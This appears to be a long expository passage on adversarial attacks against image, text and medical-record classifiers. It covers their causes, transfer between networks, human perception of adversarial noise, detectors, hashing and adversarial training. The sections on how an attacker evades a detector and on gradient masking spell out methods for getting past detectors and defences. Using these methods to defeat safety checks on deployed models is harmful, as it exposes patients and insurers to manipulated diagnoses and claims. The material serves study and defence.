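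In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They also scored well above chance on the other three sets. Mouton and colleagues used only 32 by 32 pixel images and one type of network, so larger images could give different results. They didn't run the shifted version, so Goh's objection could still partly apply.

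### What the experiment leaves open

These experiments show that useful but fragile patterns exist and that attacks can exploit them, but not that every attack does. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't.

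Researchers also disagree about how real the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn a good general description of images from them alone. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) reports research in which the patterns worked for training with labels but did poorly in training without labels and in transfer to new tasks. The patterns also sometimes mean something to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

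Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether non-robust features explain why small changes work. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which hardened networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks even without an attacker. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that hardened models systematically drop non-robust features, though its explanation for this is a hypothesis. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that the whole set of images a network assigns to a class has fewer dimensions in hardened networks, a broader change that the loss of particular features wouldn't explain.

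### Errors close to everything

The third explanation doesn't depend on what a network has learned. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which the right answer is never in doubt. Every point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which. The network they trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points.

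PGD still found errors, even though it had to stay on the sphere, where the correct label can't change. On average, the nearest error was 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Errors are furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around a pole. But in n dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts only about 2.33/√n above the equator, or 0.10 when n is 500. For an error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than

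Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.21.

The limit assumes that the classifier makes some errors. A perfect classifier of the spheres exists, since it only has to measure the distance from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network well suited to the task. With enough data, it became perfect and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, it made no errors in random testing but still had adversarial examples.

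A similar calculation links adversarial errors to errors on images with random noise, using an inequality explained in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 150,528 values typically moves the image about 39 from the original in ℓ2 distance. If a classifier gets 1% of such noisy images wrong, at least half of all the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an image it gets wrong. This result requires no assumption about photographs, but it applies only to images that are already noisy.

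### Does this hold for real photographs?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. Then the share of that class that the classifier either gets wrong already or gets wrong after some change of ℓ2 size ε is at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

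Here U measures how concentrated the class is. If its images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, like the static on an old television, U is 1. A change of size 1 is then enough for 99.97% of them.

Photographs are very different from static because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If each value in a class covers just half of its range, then U for an image with 150,528 values is 2^150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129. Changing every value by 0.02 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 7.8. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the exact limit for real photographs.

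Human vision is an obvious objection to the claim that geometry makes errors from tiny perturbations unavoidable. The theorem covers any way of assigning labels to images, including a person's. If it guaranteed an error within a brightness level or two of nearly every photograph, people would make such errors too, yet they still see the same mole. The objection isn't conclusive, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and search for errors as thoroughly as in a model. But it suggests that real photographs don't meet the theorem's assumptions closely enough for it to explain why invisible noise works.

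Experiments on digits support the same conclusion. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and was on average 6.59 away from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry would thus allow a network to be about five times as robust at a similar error rate.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that the number of dimensions isn't the cause by itself. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a block of four identical pixels doubles the ℓ2 size of both the unavoidable perturbation and the image, so their ratio stays the same. They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. The photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training, which they attribute to the photographs' greater complexity.

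*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives the geometric view some support by proving that convolutional networks with random parameters have adversarial examples. Such networks have learned nothing from data, so useful patterns in the data can't be the only cause. The proof gives little indication of how much the geometry matters after training.

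### Why the changes transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, and so share its weaknesses. They made adversarial digits for one network and tested them on a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the original network and the linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The original network and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Both rates are well above chance, and the rate is higher for the linear classifier, as expected if their explanation is right.

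According to Ilyas and colleagues, networks share weaknesses because they learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas's group trained five types of network on the altered images with shifted labels, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images. Nakkiran's result also fits this explanation, because he designed his uninformative examples not to transfer. However, five types of network is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't prove that shared features cause the shared weaknesses.

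Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, describe an earlier experiment in which networks trained on the same task had strongly correlated internal descriptions of their inputs. Penalising this correlation during training greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks. This supports the idea that perturbations transfer because networks share features, though it doesn't show whether those features are useful.

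The geometric explanation does little to account for transfer. It implies that each network has errors near most inputs, but two networks could have them in different places.

### Turns, words and codes

An attacker who rotates and shifts an image controls only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, and can't choose how each pixel changes. The attack therefore can't work by combining many tiny, chosen pixel changes. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain it either, because the theorem assumes the attacker can change the image in any direction.

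A more likely cause is missing invariance. Nothing in an ordinary network guarantees the same answer when an image is rotated, and downsampling breaks even the invariance to shifts that the network is designed to have. The experiments by Engstrom and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, training on rotated and shifted images helped a great deal against rotations and shifts, while making the network robust to pixel noise barely helped. If the same fragile patterns caused both problems, robustness to pixel noise should have helped more. Calling any feature that fails under rotation "non-robust" would fit the definition, which allows any set of changes, but it wouldn't explain the failure.

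The theory of many tiny effects also doesn't explain well why replacing one word or diagnosis code works. Shafahi and colleagues have a separate theorem for changes to a few values, but it requires changing roughly √n of them, or 388 in the 224-by-224 image. Even for images that look like static, changing that many guarantees success on only 26% of them. The theorem can't explain why changing a single pixel can work, and it doesn't cover words.

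In text and coded records, the more likely cause is that the classifier relies heavily on a few words or codes. TextFooler was much more effective when it chose words by their influence than when it chose them at random, and random code swaps hardly ever fooled the models that MedAttacker attacked. These results show that influence is concentrated, but they don't explain why. A classifier may have seen too few examples of a rare code, or the code may mark a real difference between patients. Some attacks may have succeeded simply because the replacement changed the meaning.

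Tables fall in between. In the linear worked example, chosen noise was 388 times as effective as random noise, but for a table with 186 columns the factor would be only 14. A few influential columns probably matter more than the number of columns, since freezing some columns in FraudBench prevented nearly all the changed answers on online payments.

Non-robust features may also explain attacks on records, but this is still a conjecture because Ilyas and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues tested only images. Researchers could run a similar experiment with diagnosis codes by giving each patient a random label, swapping codes until a model predicted that label, and training a new model on the altered records alone. If the new model did well on unaltered records, the swaps would contain real regularities in the data. If it did no better than guessing, the swaps would more likely be exploiting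 quirks of the first model.

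## Why do people and programs miss these changes?

A person who reviews an input usually sees only the altered version. Without the original to compare it with, they can judge only whether it looks odd, and most adversarially perturbed inputs don't.

Noise of one or two brightness levels out of 255 is too faint for most people to see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) also points out that human eyes resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network processes the whole image at the same resolution. A rotation is easy to see but unremarkable because, as Finlayson and colleagues note in the *Science* article, a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle. A well-chosen synonym also reads normally, though judges spotted many of the cruder replacements in film reviews.

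Finlayson and colleagues describe attacks that use billing codes which are "individually truthful" but together bring an unusually high payment. An auditor who compares such a claim with the patient's file will find support for every code. False codes, such as those in the MedAttacker example, are easier to catch in principle because the file wouldn't support them.

A reviewer could also check the classifier's answer without looking for tampering. This works for clear-cut cases but much less well for borderline ones, where Finlayson and colleagues observe that even specialists disagree. Suppose two dermatologists disagree about 2% of clear-cut moles and 40% of borderline ones. If an attacker reverses the classifier's answers on 50 clear-cut moles, a reviewer will disagree with about 49 of them instead of the usual one. On 50 borderline moles, the reviewer will disagree with about 30 instead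 of the usual 20. No single disagreement about a borderline mole is suspicious, and the overall excess is hard to notice. A hospital can't solve this by keeping borderline cases away from the classifier, because it is likely to be most useful for those cases.

### Does noise made for machines affect people?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial noise could also mislead people. They computed the noise on ten networks, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. They then showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flickering random patterns. The participants chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

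The noise changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, which is easy to see. Strong noise could cause mistakes only by making a picture less clear, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same noise upside down, which is equally strong but no longer lines up with the picture. The upside-down noise changed two other networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the normal noise fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

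People made more mistakes when the noise was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for what appears to be the same experiment. The effect varied from person to person. With cats and dogs, for example, 22 of 35 participants did worse when the noise was the right way up.

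In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw an aeroplane with noise that pushed networks towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They were more likely than chance to choose the class that the noise favoured. Poor picture quality can't explain this, since it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the noise fooled people only when time was short. When Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the normal noise and 8.9% with the control. They suggest that such strong noise may partly hide the details people need, which may also explain some of the original effect.

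They therefore ran further experiments with much fainter noise and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as an omelette with noise that favoured "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. In some rounds they were asked which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. When the noise changed pixels by no more than two brightness levels, people chose the version with the matching noise 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had played no part in making the noise chose that version 85.3% of the time.

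The effect on people is tiny but statistically reliable, since 389 people took part and the bias grew with stronger noise. The two pictures also differed only in their noise, by design. When participants only had to name what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with noise of 16 levels. The result supports the idea that the noise contains real patterns to which people are slightly sensitive. It gives little reason to think that faint noise would change a doctor's diagnosis, or that a doctor would notice it.

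Researchers disagree more about images with obvious changes, such as patterns that look like television static to a person but that a network classifies as an object. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can anticipate the label a machine will give to many kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement to the limited choice of answers and to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With controls for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

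### What detectors measure

A detector is a program that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them or send them to a person. Most detectors rely on a statistical trace that adversarial examples supposedly leave. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Between them, the detectors used several kinds of trace.

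The most direct way to find the trace that an adversarial change leaves is to train a second network on normal and adversarial images, or on the internal values that the classifier computes from them. Another way is to add an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself.

Other detectors use principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most among real images to those that vary least. Adversarial digits contained unusually large amounts of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels at the edge are almost always exactly black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. The difference didn't appear in CIFAR-10 photographs, and an attacker can avoid it in digits by leaving the edge pixels unchanged.

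A density detector measures how close an image is to familiar ones. It takes the classifier's internal description of the image and computes its distance d from the description of each training image in the predicted class. The density is the average of

e^(−d²/σ²)

over those training images, where σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. If σ is 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78, while one at a distance of 2 contributes only 0.02. A low average means that the image is unlike the others in its supposed class. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so the detector would have trusted it more.

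A randomness detector runs the classifier about 30 times with different parts switched off at random. The answers should stay much the same for a normal image but may vary for an adversarial one. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, it caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

Some detectors failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. One had caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. It caught 81% of those altered by Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, while wrongly flagging 28% of normal images. A statistical test that compares whole batches of images couldn't distinguish 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 photographs from normal ones.

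### How an attacker evades a detector

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence or detector it must defeat. Carlini and Wagner's main method was to treat "detected" as one more wrong answer. They combined the classifier and detector into a single function, with the classifier's usual raw scores plus an extra score for "detected":

extra score = (detector score + 1) × highest raw score

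The detector score is positive when the detector would raise an alarm. Suppose an altered mole image gets raw scores of 5 for "malignant" and 2 for "benign", and a detector score of 0.4. The extra score is (1 + 0.4) × 5 = 7, so "detected" has the highest score. If further changes to the pixels lower the detector score to −0.2, the extra score is (1 − 0.2) × 5 = 4. "Malignant" now has the highest score, and the detector raises no alarm. The attacker can search for those changes with the same gradient method as before.

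Against the density detector, they instead added a penalty to the attack that disappears once the image looks at least as typical as the median training image. The average ℓ2 size of the noise shows how much harder each detector made the attack:

| Detector | Data | Noise without the detector | Noise that also evades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network, reading the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
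| Second network, reading internal values | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The first two detectors had caught about 98% of altered digits, but the adaptive attack beat both every time with only slightly more noise. The density detector helped somewhat on digits, because beating it took noise of 3.81, which a person can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

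The randomness detector was harder to beat and still caught 60% of images from the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own formula, which mixed raw scores with a quantity based on probabilities. They switched to a different approach and eventually defeated all ten detectors. An adaptive attack may fail only because it was badly designed, and a detector's developers could easily mistake that failure for proof that the detector is robust.

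Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner trained the target, a digit classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, on half of the training data and gave the attacker the other half. The attacker trained a copy and altered digits to fool it. Those digits also fooled the target 98% of the time, the same rate as for an unprotected classifier, with noise only 4% larger.

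### Why a strong detector would be surprising

Flagging suspicious images and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that if a detector works against every change up to size ε, one can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2.

Suppose the detector works up to 0.02 on a photograph of a benign mole. This means that the system correctly labels the unaltered photograph "benign", and that any version within 0.02 of it either gets the same answer or sets off an alarm. An attacker now submits a version that differs by 0.01. The new classifier handles it as follows:

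1. It runs the detector. If there is no alarm, it gives the system's answer, which must be "benign".
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all images within 0.01 of the submitted one until it finds one that sets off no alarm, and gives the answer for that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within 0.01 of the input and sets off no alarm. It might find a different image, but that one is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 from the original. By assumption, any image that close that sets off no alarm gets the answer "benign". The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

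The search would take impossibly long for real images, so nobody could use this classifier, but it helps check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, reportedly missed 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 size of up to 4 and wrongly flagged 20% of normal images, while the classifier it was paired with was wrong 5% of the time. Even if these errors never overlap, the system is right on at least 56% of images (100 − 19 − 20 − 5). By Tramèr's theorem, a slow classifier could then get 56% right against changes of up to 2, whereas the best classifier he knew of got 10% right.

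Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade detection. Other researchers had already broken several of them.

The theorem doesn't prove that these 12 claims are false. A slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one, although Tramèr argues that the main shortage at present is training data, not computing time. The method also can't assess a detector whose developers report only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't give the rates of missed attacks and false alarms at any one setting. Finally, the method requires the size of a change to behave like a distance, so that two changes of size 0.01 can't add up to more than 0.02. The usual measure of a visible patch, the number of adjoining pixels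 it covers, doesn't satisfy this rule.

The number of changed diagnosis codes does satisfy it, so the theorem should apply to coded records too. The search might even be practical for these records, because one with 90 codes and ten possible substitutes for each has only about 400,000 versions with up to two codes changed, which a computer could check. A detector that reliably caught changes of up to four codes would then give a usable classifier that withstood changes of up to two. None of the studies of attacks on diagnosis codes described earlier tested such a detector.

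### Are attacks on medical images easier to detect?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that simple detectors worked remarkably well on medical images. They trained classifiers for the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues, attacked them with PGD and three other methods, and tested four detectors. They measured each detector by its AUC, here for telling altered images from normal ones. The lowest AUC against any of the four attacks was:

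| Detector | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Internal values | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Internal values, simplified | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.865 |
| Distances to nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.784 | 0.648 |

The density and internal-value detectors were almost perfect. Detectors trained on images from one attack also recognised images from the other three. By contrast, earlier studies using ordinary photographs had often found AUCs below 0.8 for some of the same attacks.

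Ma and colleagues suggest that a network can represent medical images more simply. Typically only a small part of the network's internal map responds to a medical image, so a disturbance elsewhere in the map is easier to notice. The attacks also shifted the network's attention from the diseased area to parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis. In a photograph of a cat, the attention moved only from the ear to the face.

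However, none of the four attacks was designed to avoid detection, and the density detector is of the same type that Carlini and Wagner defeated. Ma and colleagues expect that an attack concentrated on the diseased area could fool both the classifier and the detector. Qingsong Yao and others later designed an attack to exploit this weakness by keeping the network's internal description of the altered image close to its descriptions of normal images. The attack got past several detectors on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The near-perfect AUCs therefore show that standard attacks leave a strong trace in medical images, but they don't show that all attacks do.

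Some medical defences other than detectors have the same problem. In 2026, Loughzali and colleagues tested six such defences for medical image tokenizers, and several failed once the attacker took the defence into account.

### Rare words and unusual values

Synonym attacks leave a different trace, since they often replace a word with a rarer one. Maximilian Mozes and others used this to build a detector that replaces each rare word with a more common one of similar meaning and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. A large fall suggests that somebody chose the rare word for its effect on the classifier.

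The classifier gives the altered version of the invented clinical note a risk of 40%, so it is 60% confident that the patient is low-risk. Changing "lumbago" back to "back pain" raises the risk to 60%, so confidence in "low-risk" falls from 60% to 40%. A detector that flags any fall of more than ten percentage points would flag this note.

It would also flag a note by a doctor who always writes "lumbago". An attacker who knows about the detector can stick to replacements that are as common as the original words. "Alcohol dependence" would probably pass, since it is an ordinary phrase in medical notes. This restriction leaves the attacker fewer words to choose from, so the detector could still make some attacks fail.

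A program can easily find misspellings, but it is hard to tell which are deliberate because hospital notes contain so many accidental ones. The z-score check in FraudBench showed that unusual values are a weak clue in tables too.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade can be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 100 contain an adversarial perturbation. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest claims:

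| | Number of claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged claims are attacks. If a person needs ten minutes to check each claim, the insurer will spend about 1,700 hours to find 95 attacks, or nearly 18 hours per attack. Many of the altered claims will also look normal to the people checking them, even on close inspection.

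For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest claims. Small tests can't show that a detector is this accurate. Ma and colleagues had only 107 skin images for testing their detectors. A detector that raised no false alarms on 107 normal images could still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, which would mean about 28,000 false alarms in this example.

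The insurer could run a second detector on the flagged claims. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both detectors would flag about 90 attacks and 100 honest claims. In practice, an honest but unusual claim might well be flagged by both.

When attacks are more common, a larger share of the alarms are real. If 10,000 of the million claims were altered, the same detector would find 9,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. A detector's usefulness therefore depends on how often people attack the system, which an insurer may not know.

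### Storing a fingerprint at capture

Finlayson and colleagues propose checking for changes with a hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole file. This check doesn't depend on statistical traces. When a camera or scanner takes an image, it computes the hash and stores it securely. A program computes the hash again before the image goes to the classifier, or during a later investigation, and if the two hashes differ, the file has changed. With a well-designed hash function, changing a single pixel by one brightness level gives a completely different hash.

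An attacker can't get around a hash check by choosing the noise more cleverly, because any noise changes the hash. False alarms come mainly from legitimate changes to the file, such as resizing, compressing or converting the image. A hospital can avoid most of these by keeping the original file and sending that to the classifier. It also needs to store the hashes securely, because someone who can replace both the image and its hash leaves no mismatch. Finlayson and colleagues suggest processing the original images on a third party's system, since doctors and insurers could both have reasons to alter them.

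A hash is better suited to detecting these changes than a check of the patient's identity. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often distinctive enough for a program to detect that someone has submitted another patient's picture. Adversarial noise leaves the patient's distinctive features in place, so the altered image still matches the right patient.

But a hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the device computed it. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, an eye doctor could stick an adversarial patch to the camera lens, and every photograph would then contain the patch from the start. A dermatologist could take a photograph from a misleading angle. The stored hash would match in both cases, and it would also match if someone had altered the camera's software to add noise before computing the hash.

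Hashes are even less useful for clinical notes and billing codes. They can reveal that someone edited a note after the doctor signed it, or changed a claim after the clinic sent it. But if a doctor writes "lumbago" to lower a risk score, or a billing clerk picks the combination of codes most likely to bring payment, they do so while creating the record, so a program has no earlier version to compare it with.

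## Which defences hold for which kind of data?

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence against pixel noise. A detector tries to turn altered images away, whereas adversarial training prepares the classifier to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues express the aim in one formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

As before, L is the error score, θ stands for the network's parameters, and r can be any change within the budget. The attacker solves the maximum by finding the most damaging change to a given image, and the developer solves the minimum by choosing parameters that keep even this worst error low.

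Suppose one network has an error score of 0.1 on an unaltered image of a mole and 2.5 under the worst noise, while another scores 0.3 and 0.7. Ordinary training favours the first network because its error on the unaltered image is lower, whereas adversarial training favours the second because its error under the worst noise is lower.

In practice, the developer alternates between the two problems:

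1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each one, against the network as it currently stands.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the error on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new noise because the adjusted network has different weak points.

If a network's worst error over all allowed changes were low, no attack using those changes could succeed. Mądry and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but they search for the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD), which may miss it, so the trained network is not proven to be robust.

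Training with seven steps of PGD also takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each PGD step takes about as much as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues found that the network must be larger too. A robust network has to separate the whole boxes of allowed images around the training images, not just the training images themselves, so it needs a more complicated boundary.

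### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, its best model for CIFAR-10 classified 73.71% of images correctly under noise of up to eight brightness levels. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04%, and an ordinary network scored 0%.

The table gives the leaders for four combinations of dataset and budget. The two marked "AutoAttack only" come from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 robust models with ordinary ones:

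| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) | 95.51% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | 78.80% |

The two AutoAttack-only figures are probably too high. Both models use MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations from a trained network's internal values. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack designed to defeat it. RobustBench shows a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

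The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so it may not include the best current ones. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget in their own AutoAttack test, which would put their network slightly ahead of those on the leaderboard. An attacker could still fool the network on about a quarter of the images. None of these datasets is medical.

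### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and others argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a robust classifier sometimes has to be less accurate on unaltered inputs. Their argument uses an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One input value is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others has an average only slightly above or below zero, depending on the label.

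Suppose there are 10,000 faint values, each with an average of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. One value alone is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the faint values.

An attacker who shifts every value by 0.06 turns that average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the strong value. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack, so robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this task, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

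The theorem covers only tasks of this form. People can still recognise photographs when faint noise is added, which suggests that the trade-off for photographs may come from current networks and training data, not from the task itself.

The loss of accuracy is nevertheless large in practice. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary versions of the same design where published figures existed. On average, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by 4.0 percentage points for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 for ImageNet and 14.0 for CIFAR-100. Bunzel also reports gaps of up to 29.5 points, but these compare each robust model with the best ordinary model of any design, so they include differences unrelated to adversarial training.

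The best robust models have narrowed the gap with ordinary models on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues' network classifies 95.76% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on RobustBench, but it is much larger and was trained on millions of extra images.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered data more for some medical datasets than for others. Wiedeman and Wang applied it to two sets of heart recordings. Accuracy on unaltered recordings fell slightly for the single-channel set, which had four classes, and considerably for the 12-channel set, which had nine. Robustness to attack improved on both.

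### Larger models and more data

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from artificial training images. The dataset has 50,000 real images, and the leading model on RobustBench was trained on an additional 300 million from a generative model. Wu and colleagues found that robust accuracy under PGD rose from 56.9% with real images alone to 73.8% when nine out of ten training images were artificial, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

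Further gains took a lot of computing. With AutoAttack as the test, Wu and colleagues obtained:

| Network | Passes through the data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 74.97% |

More computing probably can't close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the leading model, fits curves relating robust accuracy to the size of the network and the amount and quality of its data. The curves level off at about 90%. In a small test, people also did no better than about 90% on images altered to fool the model, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. Noise of up to eight levels can evidently change the correct label of such tiny images, so 100% isn't a sensible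 target.

More data helps less when it is simply a larger collection of ordinary images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, attack success was 3.2% lower with ten times as much data and 13.4% lower with a model ten times as large. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections. The tests used random changes, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, so they don't show how well the models would withstand PGD.

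For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computing it takes to harden language models that classify spam. The attack uses gradients to choose a meaningless string to add to the message. Training counts as successful when the attack works on at most 10% of messages at two consecutive checks and accuracy on unaltered messages has stayed within two percentage points of its starting value. Larger models need fewer adversarial examples, but each round of training takes more computing.

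The attack used in training also matters. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model of any size reached the 10% target when trained against a weaker attack that tries random strings.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many early defences made PGD fail without making the classifier any more robust. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A change from 0.22 to 0.221 has no effect, because both values become 0.2. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. But a change from 0.249 to 0.251 changes the rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3, so an attacker who knows where to make small changes can still cause a misclassification.

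This is called gradient masking. An attacker can get past it by rounding the image when computing the classifier's answer, but treating rounding as if it left each value unchanged when computing the gradient. This gradient is only approximate, but it usually points in a useful direction. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used these methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't depend on masking.

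They also listed warning signs that a tester can check without inventing a new attack. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker who knows the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. An attack that may change the image by any amount should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with a different one. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the attack is failing for some reason other than the classifier's robustness.

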